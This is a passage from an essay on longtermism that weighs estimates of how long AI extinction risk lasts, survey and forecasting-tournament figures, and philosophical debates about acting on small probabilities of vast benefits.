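Shulman's higher figure has a similar problem in reverse. Several of his seven reasons, such as barriers against pathogens, deal with only one kind of danger, so they can't be counted as seven separate chances of success. For total risk to become very low, a set of them has to work together, or one of the general remedies (aligned AI, lasting treaties, settlement of space) has to work extremely well. Shulman does not explain how he gets from the list to a figure above 50%.

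Neither estimate was calculated. The premises that matter give no good reason to put the probability far below 1%, and Shulman's list gives no good reason to put it above 50%. Rendall's subjective estimate is 5 to 10%. He quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it would be overconfident to give either a very high or a very low probability to humans surviving for a billion years.

### What forecasters have estimated

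Forecasts of extinction provide some evidence about the first part of the hypothesis, that risk is high now. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, which also supplied Clancy's figures, the median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. According to Rethink Priorities, both groups thought AI much less likely to cause extinction than to cause a catastrophe that humanity would survive.

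These figures are well below Ord's 10%, though he also counts a permanent loss of control that leaves people alive. Lower present risk makes the hypothesis less important even if it is true. The action worth 20,000v at a 20% risk is worth 3,000v at 3% and 380v at 0.38%. With a 1% chance of lasting safety, the last two figures drop to about 30v and 4v.

A forecast of extinction risk by 2100 cannot show whether the danger would be over by then. A 3% risk by 2100 might be all the risk that AI ever poses, or the risk might continue at 3% per century.

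In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. It asked some of them for the probability that AI would ever cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power, and others for the probability that it would do so within 100 years. The median answer to both questions was 5%. This is weak evidence that most of the researchers regard AI as a danger humanity faces once, because people who expected a 5% risk in every century should have given an answer close to 100% when there was no time limit. But they may not have been thinking about distant centuries.

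Suppose AI has surpassed people at every task for fifty years without an existential catastrophe. A more useful question would be how likely one is in the following fifty years. Neither the tournament nor the survey included this question, and both took place before the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026.

### Acting on small probabilities

If the hypothesis has only a small chance of being true, its importance depends on whether people should act on small chances of vast benefits. Philosophers use "fanaticism" for the view that a large enough benefit is worth pursuing however small its probability.

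A 1% chance is not tiny by everyday standards, since people insure their homes against fires that will almost certainly never happen. The essay *On expected utility, part 2* defends spending a career on preventing a 1% existential risk because so much is at stake, even though the work will most likely make no difference.

Expected value reasoning runs into trouble when tiny probabilities are paired with enormous payoffs. Bentham's Bulldog argues that if there is any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds, the expected value of the future is infinite. A commenter replied that this removes any reason to prefer one action to another, since every action leaves some chance of an infinite future. Chappell rejects such reasoning in the extreme case of a stranger who promises an unimaginable reward in return for your wallet. So both Chappell and Thorstad think some claims deserve almost no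 weight, but they disagree about whether to treat the prospect of lasting safety this way.

Several thinkers have proposed ignoring probabilities below a fixed threshold. The Marquis de Condorcet suggested about one in 100,000, the mathematician Émile Borel one in a million, and the philosopher Bradley Monton about one in 2 quadrillion. If an action removes a tenth of a 20% risk, and the chance of safety afterwards is 1%, the action has a one in 5,000 chance of securing a vast future, which is above all three thresholds. If the chance of safety is 0.001%, the action's chance of success falls to one in 5 million, which is above only Monton's threshold.

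Other theories of choice penalise uncertain outcomes without ignoring them. A risk-averse person may prefer a certain 50 units of good to an even chance of 100 or nothing, and may still prefer the certain good when the gamble has a higher expected value. *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?* applies such a theory to the far future. These theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, so they could count against preserving a long future if it might be terrible.

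The philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill think longtermists can avoid fanaticism. Nobody calls it fanatical to wear a seat belt on a 500-mile drive, which carries about a one-in-a-million risk of death. Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-chosen spending would have at least a one-in-100,000 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe from AI, which is at least ten times the risk of dying on that drive.

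Thorstad replies that their comparison counts only some of the uncertainty. Preventing a catastrophe secures a vast future only if the danger then ends. If there is a 1% chance of that, the billion dollars has one chance in 10 million of securing such a future, which is below Borel's threshold. Doubts about ethics and population would lower that chance further. Tarsney reaches a similar conclusion from his own model. He finds that the case for longtermism is robust for anyone willing to act on minuscule probabilities, but that for everyone else it may depend on empirical claims that are plausible but not obvious.

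The risk of dying on a 50-mile drive is about one in 10 million, and people still wear seat belts. Wearing one makes sense because a driver takes thousands of trips, and the small risks add up. Longtermists can likewise say that the world should judge their projects together because each is one of many. But the risks of a driver's trips are largely independent, whereas all these projects depend on the same hypothesis. If there is a 99% chance that the danger never ends, there is a 99% chance that none of the projects will secure a vast future, however many the world funds.
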